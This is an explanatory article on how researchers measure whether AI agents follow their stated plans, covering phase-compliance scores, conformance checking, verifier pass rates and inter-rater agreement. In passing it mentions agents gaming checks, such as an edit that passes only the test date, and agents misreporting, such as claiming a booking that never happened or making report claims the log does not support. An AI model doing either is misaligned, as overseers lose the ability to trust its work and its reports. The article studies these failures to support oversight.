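# Measuring whether AI agents act on their stated plans

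## Plans, actions and four meanings of consistency

AI agents built on language models often write a plan before they start a task, then take a series of actions, sometimes hundreds, while software logs each one. Researchers who study plan–action consistency compare the plan with the log. The comparison matters to people who approve an agent's plan before letting it work, or who read the plan afterwards to find out why the agent did what it did, because both groups rely on the plan as a guide to the agent's behaviour.

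Researchers have matched plan steps to logged actions, asked other language models to judge the match, rewritten plans to see whether behaviour changes, and tried to predict actions from plans. These methods do not all measure the same thing, because "the agent followed its plan" can mean that the actions match the plan, that the plan influenced the actions, that the plan would have helped an observer predict them, or, more loosely, that the agent did what its user wanted. An agent can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so interpreting a consistency score starts with finding out which one it measures.

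### Agents, trajectories and the ReAct loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software, called a harness or scaffold, runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the model chooses again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so the same model may behave differently in another harness.

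A *trajectory* is the ordered record of an agent's text, its actions and what the environment returned during one run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight even though the airline's database has no reservation. That statement is part of the trajectory, but it is poor evidence that the booking happened.

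Many agents run some version of the loop in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which alternates reasoning and action. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ based on its context $c_t$, which is everything it has seen and done so far. *ReAct* adds free text to the set of possible actions and calls each piece of such text a thought. A thought changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation. It only lengthens the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \text{thought})$, so that later choices can draw on it.

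A plan that an agent writes for itself in this loop is a thought like any other, and it can influence later actions only by being in the context when the model makes its next choice. Thoughts seem to help on average. Yao and colleagues compared their method with a version without the thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, the model answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and 25.7% without. On the fact-checking set Fever, the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%. These gaps are small, and because they concern thoughts in general, they don't show that any particular plan influenced any particular run.

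### Why a plan in the prompt is only advice

Developers often put a plan in the prompt themselves. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe such a plan as advisory, meaning that nothing enforces it. At every step the model reasons over its current context, which fills with file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning as the run goes on, while the plan remains a few lines near the top.

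Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. In its documentation, Anthropic describes these instructions as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance. For anything that must happen at a fixed point, such as before every commit, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that the software itself runs. Anthropic explains in its hooks guide that this avoids relying on the model to choose to act.

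*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares the two arrangements in an experiment. A model first declares a plan. In one condition, an ordinary ReAct loop receives the plan as text. In the other, software built for that type of plan controls the run, for instance by having the agent execute the current step and revise the remaining ones before continuing. In the ordinary loop, between 12% and 45% of trajectories, depending on the model, kept all the checkable steps in their declared order on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%. Oota and colleagues did not run this check on the software-controlled condition because the software enforces the order, so a perfect score would not show whether the agent follows a plan when it could do otherwise.

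### The date parser

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a date parser, a piece of code that turns text such as "3 March 2024" into a date the computer can work with. The agent writes this plan:

1. Read the parser.
2. Write a failing test (one that the buggy code does not pass).
3. Edit the parser.
4. Run the test.

The log then shows six actions: read, edit, write test, run test, edit, run test.

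The log doesn't settle whether the agent followed its plan. Each of the four steps has at least one action that could count as carrying it out, but the agent edited the parser before it had a test, and the reason to write a failing test first is to demonstrate the bug before changing the code. The first edit may have been a false start, after which the agent returned to the plan, wrote the test, saw it fail and made the real fix at the fifth action. Or the agent may have ignored the plan and fixed the bug the way it usually does. The log's score therefore depends on the scoring rule.

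It helps to specify which text the log is being compared with. The *goal* is a working parser. The four-step list is a *stated plan*, because the agent wrote it. If the user or a developer had put the same four steps in the prompt, they would be an *instructed plan*. And if the agent writes "now I'll run the test" just before running it, that is a one-step statement of intent. The next action can easily match such a statement, because nothing has happened in between to change the agent's course. A plan is harder to follow because it covers actions several steps away, which the agent will choose after seeing results it does not yet have. In a ReAct trajectory, plans and one-step intentions both appear as thoughts, so a researcher who scores all thoughts together mixes a hard test with an easy one.

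Liu and colleagues studied instructed plans, while Oota and colleagues studied stated plans, where the same model wrote the plan and carried it out. Results for one kind of plan may not apply to the other. A model's own plan probably reflects how that model tends to work, so the agent's actions may match the plan even if it never looks at the plan again. A developer's plan can conflict with those tendencies.

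### Adherence, dependence, predictive value and goal fidelity

*Plan adherence* is how far the logged actions carry out the steps of the plan, regardless of what caused the actions. It can be scored from one plan and one log.

*Plan dependence* is how much the agent's actions would have changed if the plan had been different. Researchers can't measure this from a single log. They have to rerun the agent with the plan altered or removed, and they need several runs because agents vary from run to run even when nothing changes. The variation is large. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the prompt, an agent built on GPT-5 mini fixed 34 software bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan in place, but only 4 of the 34 showed a consistent difference over repeated runs.

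The *predictive value* of a plan is how much knowing it improves a forecast of the actions beyond what the forecaster already knew, so it depends on the forecaster. The plan "read the parser" is informative to somebody who has never seen a coding agent, but it doesn't improve the forecast of somebody who has watched a hundred runs start that way.

*Goal fidelity* is how far the actions serve the agent's goal, whether or not they follow the plan. An agent could carry out all four steps on the date parser but, at step 3, write an edit that returns the right answer only for the date in the test. It would adhere perfectly to the plan and leave the parser broken. Conversely, an agent could read the parser, find that the bug is in another file, drop the plan and fix the bug there. This is *replanning*, which means replacing or revising the plan during a run. Replanning lowers adherence to the original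 plan even when it is sensible, and deciding when it is sensible needs a separate theory.

Real agents can adhere to a plan without depending on it. Liu and colleagues collected 21,120 trajectories from agents fixing bugs in real software projects, using four language models and eight variants of the prompt. The standard plan in the prompt had four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. When they deleted the plan, most trajectories of Devstral-small, a model specialized in coding, still went through the four phases in that order, with some other actions in between, and the agent fixed only slightly fewer bugs. The model already had this routine, presumably from training. Its high scores on phases and order with the plan in the prompt are therefore weak evidence that the plan affected its behavior.

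DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse. It complied with the plan less than the other three models did, skipping phases or taking them out of order. Yet without the plan it did little besides navigating and patching, and its success rate fell substantially. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan can guide an agent's step-by-step reasoning even when the agent does not properly follow it. That is plausible, but the model also performed much worse when they added a harmless final step to the plan, summarizing the changes, with tool-calling failures in 413 runs. Some of its apparent dependence on the plan may therefore be sensitivity to any change in the prompt.

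A plan can also have predictive value when the agent's actions don't depend on it. Suppose an agent tests first on some bugs and edits first on others, depending on how the bug report reads, and its plan matches the order it is about to use. The plan helps an observer forecast the run, but swapping in a different plan would not change what the agent does. Conversely, if a developer gives an agent the same instructed plan every time, the plan may shape every run, but an observer who has seen the earlier runs learns nothing more from reading it.

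Mintzberg and Waters (1985) encountered a version of this problem in studying organizations. They distinguished an organization's intended strategy, which its leaders set out in advance, from its realized strategy, the pattern in what the organization went on to do. A realized strategy is deliberate to the extent that it came about as the leaders intended, and emergent to the extent that the pattern formed without an intention or despite one. They treated the two as ends of a continuum, with real strategies somewhere along it. An outside observer can't tell from conduct alone where on the continuum a case belongs. Devstral-small's four-phase routine looks deliberate when the plan is in the prompt, but the same routine is almost entirely emergent when the model follows it without the plan.

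### Construct validity, base rates and kappa

Plan dependence, like "reasoning", can't be measured directly, so researchers count something else and hope that it tracks the property they care about. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

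*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard ways to look for such evidence, using mathematics tests as the example. Scores on two mathematics tests should rise and fall together (convergent validity). They should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity), since otherwise they may be measuring general test performance. By the same logic, an adherence score should agree more with other adherence scores than with, say, the length of the run. Liu and colleagues checked something close to this and found only a very weak correlation, at most 0.2, between their compliance score and the size and complexity of the trajectory. The score is therefore not just a measure of run length, but this check does not show whether it measures habit.

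To judge whether a match between plan and action could be habit, we need the action's *base rate*, which is how often it occurs in runs where no plan calls for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent without a plan reads the parser first in 95 of 100 runs and writes a test before its first edit in 20 of 100. A match on "read the parser" would then be almost no evidence that the plan mattered, while a match on "write a failing test" before editing would be some evidence. An adherence score that gives each step equal credit ignores this difference.

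Base rates also distort agreement between raters. Whether a step "counts" as done is often a judgement, so researchers have two people, or a person and a *language-model judge* (a model that reads a trajectory and scores it against written criteria), rate the same cases. Raw agreement flatters them, because two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

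$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which two obstetricians label 20 fetal heart traces normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is $0.30 \times 0.45 + 0.70 \times 0.55 = 0.52$, and kappa is 0.69.

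Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare, because agreement on the common label then accounts for most of the raw figure. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of 100 trajectories as plan violations but never flag the same one. They agree on 90% of the trajectories, but chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore slightly below zero, which is appropriate because the raters did not agree on any violation.

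A high kappa shows only that raters apply a label in the same way. Liu and colleagues had two people label 320 actions by phase, such as testing or patching, and compared their labels with those of an automatic program. Agreement among the three was 0.99 on a statistic related to kappa that handles more than two raters. But only the runs without the plan could begin to show whether Devstral-small wrote its tests because of the plan.

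## Matching plan steps to logged actions

To score plan adherence, a researcher has to split the plan into units small enough to check, label each logged action by the kind of step it could carry out, match the actions to the units, and turn the result into a number. Reasonable choices in this process lead to quite different results. The plan for the date parser was to read the parser, write a failing test, edit the parser and run the test. The log recorded six actions: read, edit, write test, run test, edit, run test. Depending on the method, this run gets a score from 0.80 to 0.91, a pass, or a fail.

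Labelling each logged action with the plan step it serves is usually the hardest part. An agent's log consists of file openings, shell commands and short scripts, and the same command can serve different steps. For example, an agent may run a test to demonstrate a bug or to confirm a fix, often with the same command.

### Scoring by phase

Liu and colleagues simplified the labelling by using the four phases of the standard plan: navigation (N), reproduction (R), patch (P) and validation (V). Their program labels an action as navigation if it inspects files or directories, and as a patch if it edits the application's code. Writing or running the agent's own tests counts as reproduction before any edit to the application, and as validation after one. Running tests that were already in the project counts as regression testing, which is outside the standard plan. When the agent runs a script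 directly, the program checks the script for signs of a test, such as assertions or imports of a testing library.

The run then becomes a string of letters. In one successful run, DeepSeek-R1 opened the buggy file (N), wrote and ran a test (R), edited the file (P), wrote and ran a fuller test (V), edited again to handle corner cases (P) and reran the test (V). This counts as full compliance because the method allows an agent to revisit phases.

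Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ the number of phases in it, and $S$ the set of phases that appear in the run. *Plan phase compliance* is the share of planned phases that appear at least once:

$$PPC = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}$$

*Plan order compliance* uses the position $i_k$ at which each planned phase $k$ first appears in the run. With these positions listed in the order of the plan, the score is the length of the longest increasing subsequence (LIS), meaning the longest selection of numbers that rises from left to right, divided by the number of phases:

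$$POC = \frac{\text{LIS}(i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m}$$

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent began reproduction before looking at the code, and N, R, P and V first appeared at positions 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so the score is 3/4.

*Plan phase fidelity* falls when the run contains kinds of activity that the plan does not mention:

$$PPF = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}$$

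Overall plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

In the date parser example, the agent edits the parser in its second action, so every later test action counts as validation. The string is N, P, V, V, P, V, which contains no reproduction. Phase compliance and order compliance are both 3/4, fidelity is 1, and the overall score is 0.83.

Someone who labelled the test by its content might count it as reproduction, because the plan called for a new test at step 2 and the agent wrote one, although late. N, R, P and V then first appear at positions 1, 3, 2 and 4. Phase compliance rises to 1, while order compliance stays at 3/4 and fidelity at 1, so the overall score is 0.91. The same actions count as a skipped phase under the timing rule and as two phases in the wrong order under the content rule.

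The timing rule defines reproduction as coming before the first edit and validation as coming after it, so R, P and V can never appear in the wrong order. In the standard plan, only navigation can be out of place. An agent that edits first and tests later, which is probably the violation most programmers would worry about, counts as having skipped reproduction.

A missing phase lowers order compliance as well as phase compliance, because the denominator is still $m$. Order compliance can therefore never exceed phase compliance, and it can be low even when nothing happened out of order. For example, when the harness repeated the standard plan every five steps, GPT-5 mini's successful runs averaged 0.71 on both measures. Equal averages mean that, give or take rounding, the agent completed the phases it did take in the right order. The gap between the two scores measures disorder separately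 from omission.

Fixing a bug nearly always requires reading some code and then changing it. An agent that does only this minimum and ignores the other half of the plan scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an overall compliance of 0.63. The useful part of the scale for successful runs therefore starts well above zero.

Fidelity counts which kinds of activity occur, not how often. If an agent runs the project's existing tests once, fidelity drops from 1 to 4/5, and running them forty more times doesn't lower it further.

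### How four models followed the standard plan

Liu and colleagues applied these measures to about 2,000 runs with the standard plan in the prompt. The runs used bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. Devstral-small followed the phases in order most consistently, but it lost points on fidelity because it took many actions outside the plan, including frequent runs of existing tests. Liu and colleagues consider running these tests useful and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete, so the lower score partly reflects a gap in the plan.

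DeepSeek-V3 had a fidelity of 0.99 but often skipped phases or did them out of order, though less often than DeepSeek-R1. Both DeepSeek models often tried to reproduce the bug before navigating the code, which is the only kind of ordering problem the timing rule can detect.

GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. On easier bugs, where the issue description often contains enough information to find the fault, it tended to go straight from reading to patching. It followed the plan more closely on harder bugs. Its average compliance could therefore differ between two benchmarks just because one has a larger share of easy bugs.

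Compliance was higher in successful runs for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). It was also higher for DeepSeek-V3, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, compliance was higher in unsuccessful runs, but this could also be chance (p = 0.285). Hard bugs lead GPT-5 mini both to follow the plan and to fail, which might explain the reversal. Difficulty could also distort the positive results, for instance if hard bugs cause an agent to fail and to stop before validation. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence that following the plan fixed the bugs.

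Run length may also influence the scores. A longer run has more chances to reach every planned phase, which raises phase compliance, but also more chances to include something unplanned, which lowers fidelity. These effects may offset each other, so the very weak correlation between overall compliance and run size doesn't rule out an influence. By one count of distinct actions, Devstral-small's runs averaged 86 and GPT-5 mini's 38, and both models lost points on fidelity. DeepSeek-V3's runs averaged 15, and it lost hardly any.

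Liu and colleagues also tried SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose bugs are less likely to have been in the models' training data. Across all versions of the plan, compliance was 13% lower on average. The agents spent much of their effort going back and forth between navigation and patching, and often didn't reach validation. The comparison used only 31 bugs, chosen because at least one of the models could fix them.

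### Alignment and fitness in process mining

Researchers who study business processes worked on a similar problem long before language-model agents existed. Companies keep written models of how an order or a claim should proceed, and their software logs what happens to each one. Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, asked whether the model and the log conform to each other. *Conformance checking* is now a branch of process mining, the study of processes through their event logs. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) divides its main techniques into rule-based checks, token replay and alignments. All of them identify where a logged sequence departs from the model, and they can also measure its degree of conformance, called *fitness*.

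Rule-based checks are the simplest. For the date parser, a rule might be that the agent must not edit the parser before writing a test. The run breaks this rule at its second action. The check is blunt, but the rule reflects the reason for writing the test first, which a general sequence-similarity score may miss.

In token replay, the plan becomes a chain in which each step uses up a token left by the step before it and leaves a token for the next. RWTH Aachen's *Are we following the expected process?* describes its four counters, which record the tokens produced ($p$), consumed ($c$), missing ($m$) and remaining ($r$). If the log contains a step whose token is not there yet, the software supplies one and counts it as missing. The usual fitness formula is

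$$f = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m}{c}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r}{p}\right)$$

The early edit in our example needs a token that only the test-writing step produces, so one token is missing. The agent runs the test twice, which puts two tokens at the end of the chain. The plan needs only one, so one remains. The run produces seven tokens and consumes seven, including those that start and finish it, so its fitness is 6/7, or 0.86.

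Berti and van der Aalst, in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, recount that token replay was once the standard method and that alignments displaced it. An alignment pairs the log with the plan, leaving gaps where one has no counterpart in the other. A pair of matching steps is a *synchronous move*. An action with no counterpart in the plan is a *log move*, and a planned step with no counterpart in the log is a *model move*. Log moves and model moves have a cost, here 1 each, and the optimal alignment is the one with the lowest total. For the date parser it is:

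| Log | read | edit | write test | run test | edit | run test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | read | – | write test | – | edit | run test |

All four planned steps have a match, and two actions are left over, so the cost is 2. Fitness compares this cost with the worst case, in which nothing matches. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) gives a formula for a whole log, which for a single run reduces to

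$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the optimal alignment}}{\text{cost of the worst alignment}}$$

The worst alignment of six actions with four planned steps costs 10, so the fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.

The result depends on how finely we split the plan. Step 2 is to write a *failing* test, and the agent has to run the test to know that it fails. If we list that run as its own step, the plan has five steps: read, write test, run test, edit, run test. The plan's author would probably not consider this a change, but the first logged test run now matches a step, only the early edit is unmatched, and fitness rises to 1 − 1/11 = 0.91.

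Penalizing every extra action is a more serious problem, since agents explore a lot. Suppose another agent carries out the four steps perfectly but reads forty additional files along the way. The penalty is 40 out of a worst case of 48, so fitness is 0.17. An analyst can avoid this by not penalizing extra reads, but then somebody has to decide which extra actions are harmless.

The average fitness over several runs also depends on how it is calculated. *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics* (2022) takes the mean of each run's fitness, which is 0.48 for these two runs. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* adds up the costs before dividing, which gives 0.28 because the longer run has more weight.

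Alignments are most useful when a plan allows several routes. *Scalable Alignment of Process Models and Event Logs* (2019) describes the method as comparing the log with the closest permitted sequence. It also distinguishes tools that return every optimal alignment from tools that return only one. This difference can affect the diagnosis. Suppose the date parser plan lets the agent repeat "edit, run test" until the bug is gone. Two explanations of the log now have a cost of 2. In one, the agent made an unplanned edit and an unplanned test run, then followed the plan. In the other, it made its first planned edit too early, before writing the test, and did everything else in order. A tool that returns only one alignment will present one of these explanations as the finding.

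Berti and van der Aalst warn that alignments scale poorly as logs get longer and models more complex. This matters little when the plan is a single list, because a computer can align two lists of this size almost instantly. Labelling the actions is a bigger problem, because an agent's log may contain only the command it ran, whereas a business system typically records an activity under a name that an analyst can match to the model.

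### The order-preserving verifier

Oota and colleagues' verifier has to handle plans that the model writes in its own words, for tasks as different as fixing software and putting away a pepper shaker. It first removes text that does not call for an action. It then matches each remaining step to logged actions, using rules written for each benchmark that look at what the step is meant to do and to which object. Finally, it searches the whole log for a set of matches that keeps the steps in their declared order. It doesn't simply take the first match for each step, because an early match can block a later one. A run passes only if every step that the rules can score has a match in the right order, though other actions may occur in between.

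This is close to an alignment in which log moves carry no penalty and any model move means failure. The date parser run passes because read, write test, edit and run test occur in that order, at the first, third, fifth and sixth actions. The early edit counts as an extra action. If the agent had stopped after its first test run, it would have failed, because it would not have edited the parser after writing the test. Liu and colleagues' phase scores are the same for both runs, because they use only the first appearance of each phase and so leave out the agent's return to the parser.

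| Method | Treatment of the early edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phase scores, tests labelled by timing | Reproduction is missing | 0.83 |
| Phase scores, tests labelled by content | Patch precedes reproduction | 0.91 |
| Token replay | One token missing, one left over | 0.86 |
| Alignment, four steps | Early edit and first test run are extras | 0.80 |
| Alignment, five steps | Early edit is the only extra | 0.91 |
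| Order-preserving verifier | Extra action, ignored | Pass |
| Rule: no edit before a test | Violation | Fail |

Something similar happens in one of Oota and colleagues' household examples. The agent plans to take a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then do the same with a second pillow. In the log, it takes the first pillow and immediately tries to take the second. That attempt apparently fails, because after putting the first pillow on the sofa, the agent returns to the armchair and takes the second one. The planned actions occur in the planned order, so the run should pass under the stated rule. But the agent seems to have intended to carry both pillows at once, and it may have followed the plan only because the environment prevented that.

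The verifier rejects logs that are missing a planned step, but long logs can pass too easily. If an agent edits and tests repeatedly, its log will contain both "test, edit, test" and "edit, test, edit", so it could pass with either plan. One way to measure this would be to score each plan against runs of the same task in which the agent never saw a plan. The pass rate on those runs would be a base rate for the whole plan. The verifier also checks the order of actions but not whether they succeeded, so an action that changes nothing can still count as a match.

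### Pass rates and plan length

Oota and colleagues ran the verifier on the agents that had their plan only as text. These agents used three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), Mind2Web and WebArena (actions on websites), and SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, overall and by plan length.

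| Benchmark | Model | Mean steps | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 6.2 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0* |
| | Qwen | 6.1 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| | Gemma | 7.6 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 4.8 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| | Qwen | 4.8 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| | Gemma | 5.7 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
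| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 4.6 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| | Qwen | 4.8 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma | 5.6 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 5.1 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen | 6.7 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma | 5.6 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

*Few plans of this length.

The figures in the table don't entirely agree with the text around it. The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but the table gives 12.1% for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified. The text also gives 65.6–69.1% for WebArena and attributes the high rate to short plans of 3.3 to 3.8 steps. In the table, the WebArena rate goes as low as 42.2% and the plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps. The table's figures seem better to use because they are more detailed. If they are right, short plans do not explain WebArena's results, because among plans of 4–5 steps,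 agents passed in 59–69% of runs on WebArena and 37–50% on ALFWorld. The agents may be better at following plans on websites, or the matching rules for WebArena may be easier to satisfy.

Oota and colleagues conclude that agents deviate more as their plans get longer. This is true of whole plans, but it doesn't show that agents become less reliable at each step, because a plan passes the verifier only if every step succeeds. If each step has an independent 85% chance of succeeding, 44% of 5-step plans will pass, but only 20% of 10-step plans will.

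To check roughly whether the decline is steeper than this, we treat 4–5-step plans as having 4.5 steps, calculate the survival rate per step from their pass rate, and use it to predict the pass rate for plans of 6.5 steps. Each cell below gives the predicted percentage and then the reported one.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 24 / 21.4 | 23 / 9.5 | 36 / 4.8 |
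| Mind2Web | 26 / 31.2 | 19 / 17.9 | 13 / 13.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 14 / 15.5 | 11 / 13.6 | 5 / 4.1 |
| WebArena | 58 / 64.1 | 47 / 39.7 | 55 / 53.9 |

This calculation is rough because it uses the midpoints of the length groups and assumes that tasks with long and short plans are equally hard. Still, most of the predictions are close. Longer plans show little sign of making an agent less reliable per step on Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified. The clear exceptions are Qwen and Gemma on ALFWorld, where the pass rate drops much faster than predicted.

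The type of plan may account for these exceptions. Before each task, the model chose a plan type, such as sequential (a list of steps) or hierarchical (subgoals with their own steps). On ALFWorld, Gemma's sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps and passed 49.4% of the time. Its hierarchical plans averaged 10.0 steps and passed 0.8% of the time, but the per-step survival rate of its sequential plans would predict about 19%. The gap between prediction and result was also larger for models that wrote more hierarchical plans on ALFWorld. DeepSeek, whose results fit the prediction, wrote very few, Qwen wrote more, and Gemma wrote more hierarchical plans than sequential ones. With three models this is only suggestive, but part of the apparent effect of length could come from nesting.

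Each run also had a limit of 24 actions in the environment. An agent that followed a long plan faithfully but slowly would run out of actions and fail the check, so the pass rate can't distinguish it from an agent that abandoned its plan.

### Why raters agree on phases but not on plans

Agreement on Liu and colleagues' phase labels was nearly perfect (Fleiss' kappa of 0.99). Agreement was much lower when Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge whether 100 ALFWorld runs had kept to their declared plans. The two annotators agreed on 71% of the runs (Cohen's kappa of 0.35). The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other.

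Much of the difference comes from what annotators are asked to judge. An annotator of phases decides whether a single action is reading, testing or editing, and the timing rule settles the main ambiguity in advance. An annotator of plans has to decide what each step requires, as the agent worded it, whether some action satisfies it, and whether any detour matters, and then give one verdict on the whole run. This gives two annotators many more chances to disagree. If they agree on 93% of individual steps and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five steps of a plan in only about 70% of runs, though they may still reach the same verdict in some of the others.

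The phase labels were also tested on favourable cases. Liu and colleagues took the first action in each phase from 20 runs of each of the four models, which gave 320 actions. That total is possible only if all 80 runs contained all four phases, even though three of the models tended to skip reproduction. The sample therefore seems to consist of unusually orderly runs, and it leaves out actions that belong to no phase. The kappa of 0.99 shows that the program labels clear cases correctly, but it is less informative about messy runs, where an adherence score would be most useful.

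Oota and colleagues point out that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is some reassurance that it isn't unusually bad. But the annotators agreed so little that this is an easy standard to meet, and a different person with the same instructions might have produced noticeably different pass rates. Agreement also varied by model, from a kappa of 0.42 on Gemma's runs to 0.19 on Qwen's, though the Qwen figure is based on only 18 runs. The matching rules are specific to each benchmark, so a check on ALFWorld can't show whether the rules for websites or software are equally good. The difference between 68% on WebArena and 27% on ALFWorld for the same model could come partly from the rules.

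## Extracting commitments from an agent's free text

Comparing a plan with a log is easiest when the plan is a numbered list, but many agents never write one. An agent fixing a date parser might write: "The bug is probably in the month lookup. I could add a special case for short names, but rewriting the lookup would be cleaner. Let me see what the tests cover." An evaluator has to decide which of these statements are commitments before checking whether the agent kept them. Looking at the tests is clearly a commitment. Rewriting the lookup may be a commitment or only an opinion, and the special case is an option the agent rejected.

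Evaluators therefore first extract a list of commitments from the text, then look for each one in the log. An extraction error often looks exactly like a broken commitment. If the extractor wrongly lists "add a special case", the log won't contain that action, and the agent will seem to have abandoned a step it never planned. Missed commitments can make the agent look more consistent than it is. For example, an extractor that recognizes only phrases such as "let me see" will mostly find things the agent is about to do anyway.

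### What counts as a commitment

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and used a language model to list the actions that each agent said it intended to take. They checked a random sample of 50 passages by hand and found that 33 of the 171 intended actions the model listed were not in the text. Some of these came from passages where the agent described a fix without saying it would make it, or a plan without proposing to follow it. With this error rate, an agent that did everything it planned could still seem to skip about a fifth of its steps, unless the invented steps happened to match something in the log.

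Even perfect extraction would not settle which text counts as the plan. In 535 of the sessions, the agent wrote both a structured task list and plans in prose, and the overlap between the two had an average F1 score of only 0.275, where 1 means they match exactly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich explain that agents tend to write the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose later, in terms of the code they have just read. An agent could therefore follow one closely and barely follow the other.

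It helps to have written rules for what counts as a commitment. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that may have no way to keep them. Their rules exclude statements of ability ("I can set reminders"), suggestions to the user, and descriptions of what the agent is doing. Two people who applied the written protocol agreed almost perfectly on how to classify a response (kappa of 0.94). The model that extracts the promises isn't told which tools the chatbot has, so it can't use that information to interpret a vague sentence. The equivalent for plans would be to extract the commitments before looking at the log.

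These rules still leave one systematic error. When the chatbot had a scheduling tool, 16.4% of its promises that needed the tool came without a call to it. More than half of these were in replies that mainly asked for missing details, such as what time to send the reminder. Excluding those replies lowered the rate to 7.6%.

Checking can also go wrong, sometimes in the agent's favour. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check whether the log supported the claims in agents' final reports. Of 99 claims, the model labelled 66 as supported, while a human coder labelled 36. Agreement between the model and the coder had a kappa of about 0.19, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's labels.

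### Stated decisions in poker

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) shows how much the choice of extraction method can matter. Language models played Texas Hold'em poker against each other in a simulator. Under one prompt, the model had to think step by step, write its decision (fold, check, call or raise) on a separate labelled line, and then give the action in a format the simulator could carry out. Wang extracted the decision in two ways. One was a phrase parser, which searched the text for wording such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read the labelled line, or decision tag.

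| Model | Mismatch, phrase parser | Responses parsed | Mismatch, tag | Responses parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The phrase parser does badly because players discuss several options before choosing one. If a model writes "I should raise here, though against a tighter player it would be best to call", the parser records a call, and the raise that follows looks like a contradiction. If 1.8% is the true rate for Flash-Lite, the parser must have misread about a fifth of the decisions it extracted, which is close to the share of invented steps in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample. The tasks differ, but the similarity suggests that replacing a crude parser with a language model may not be enough.

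The phrase parser found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses, so Haiku's 26.4% describes only the responses that contained a phrase the parser recognized. DeepSeek-Reasoner puts its reasoning in a separate field, which left the parser only three usable responses. DeepSeek-Reasoner also often ended its turn before writing the tag, so its 1.4% leaves out 38% of its responses.

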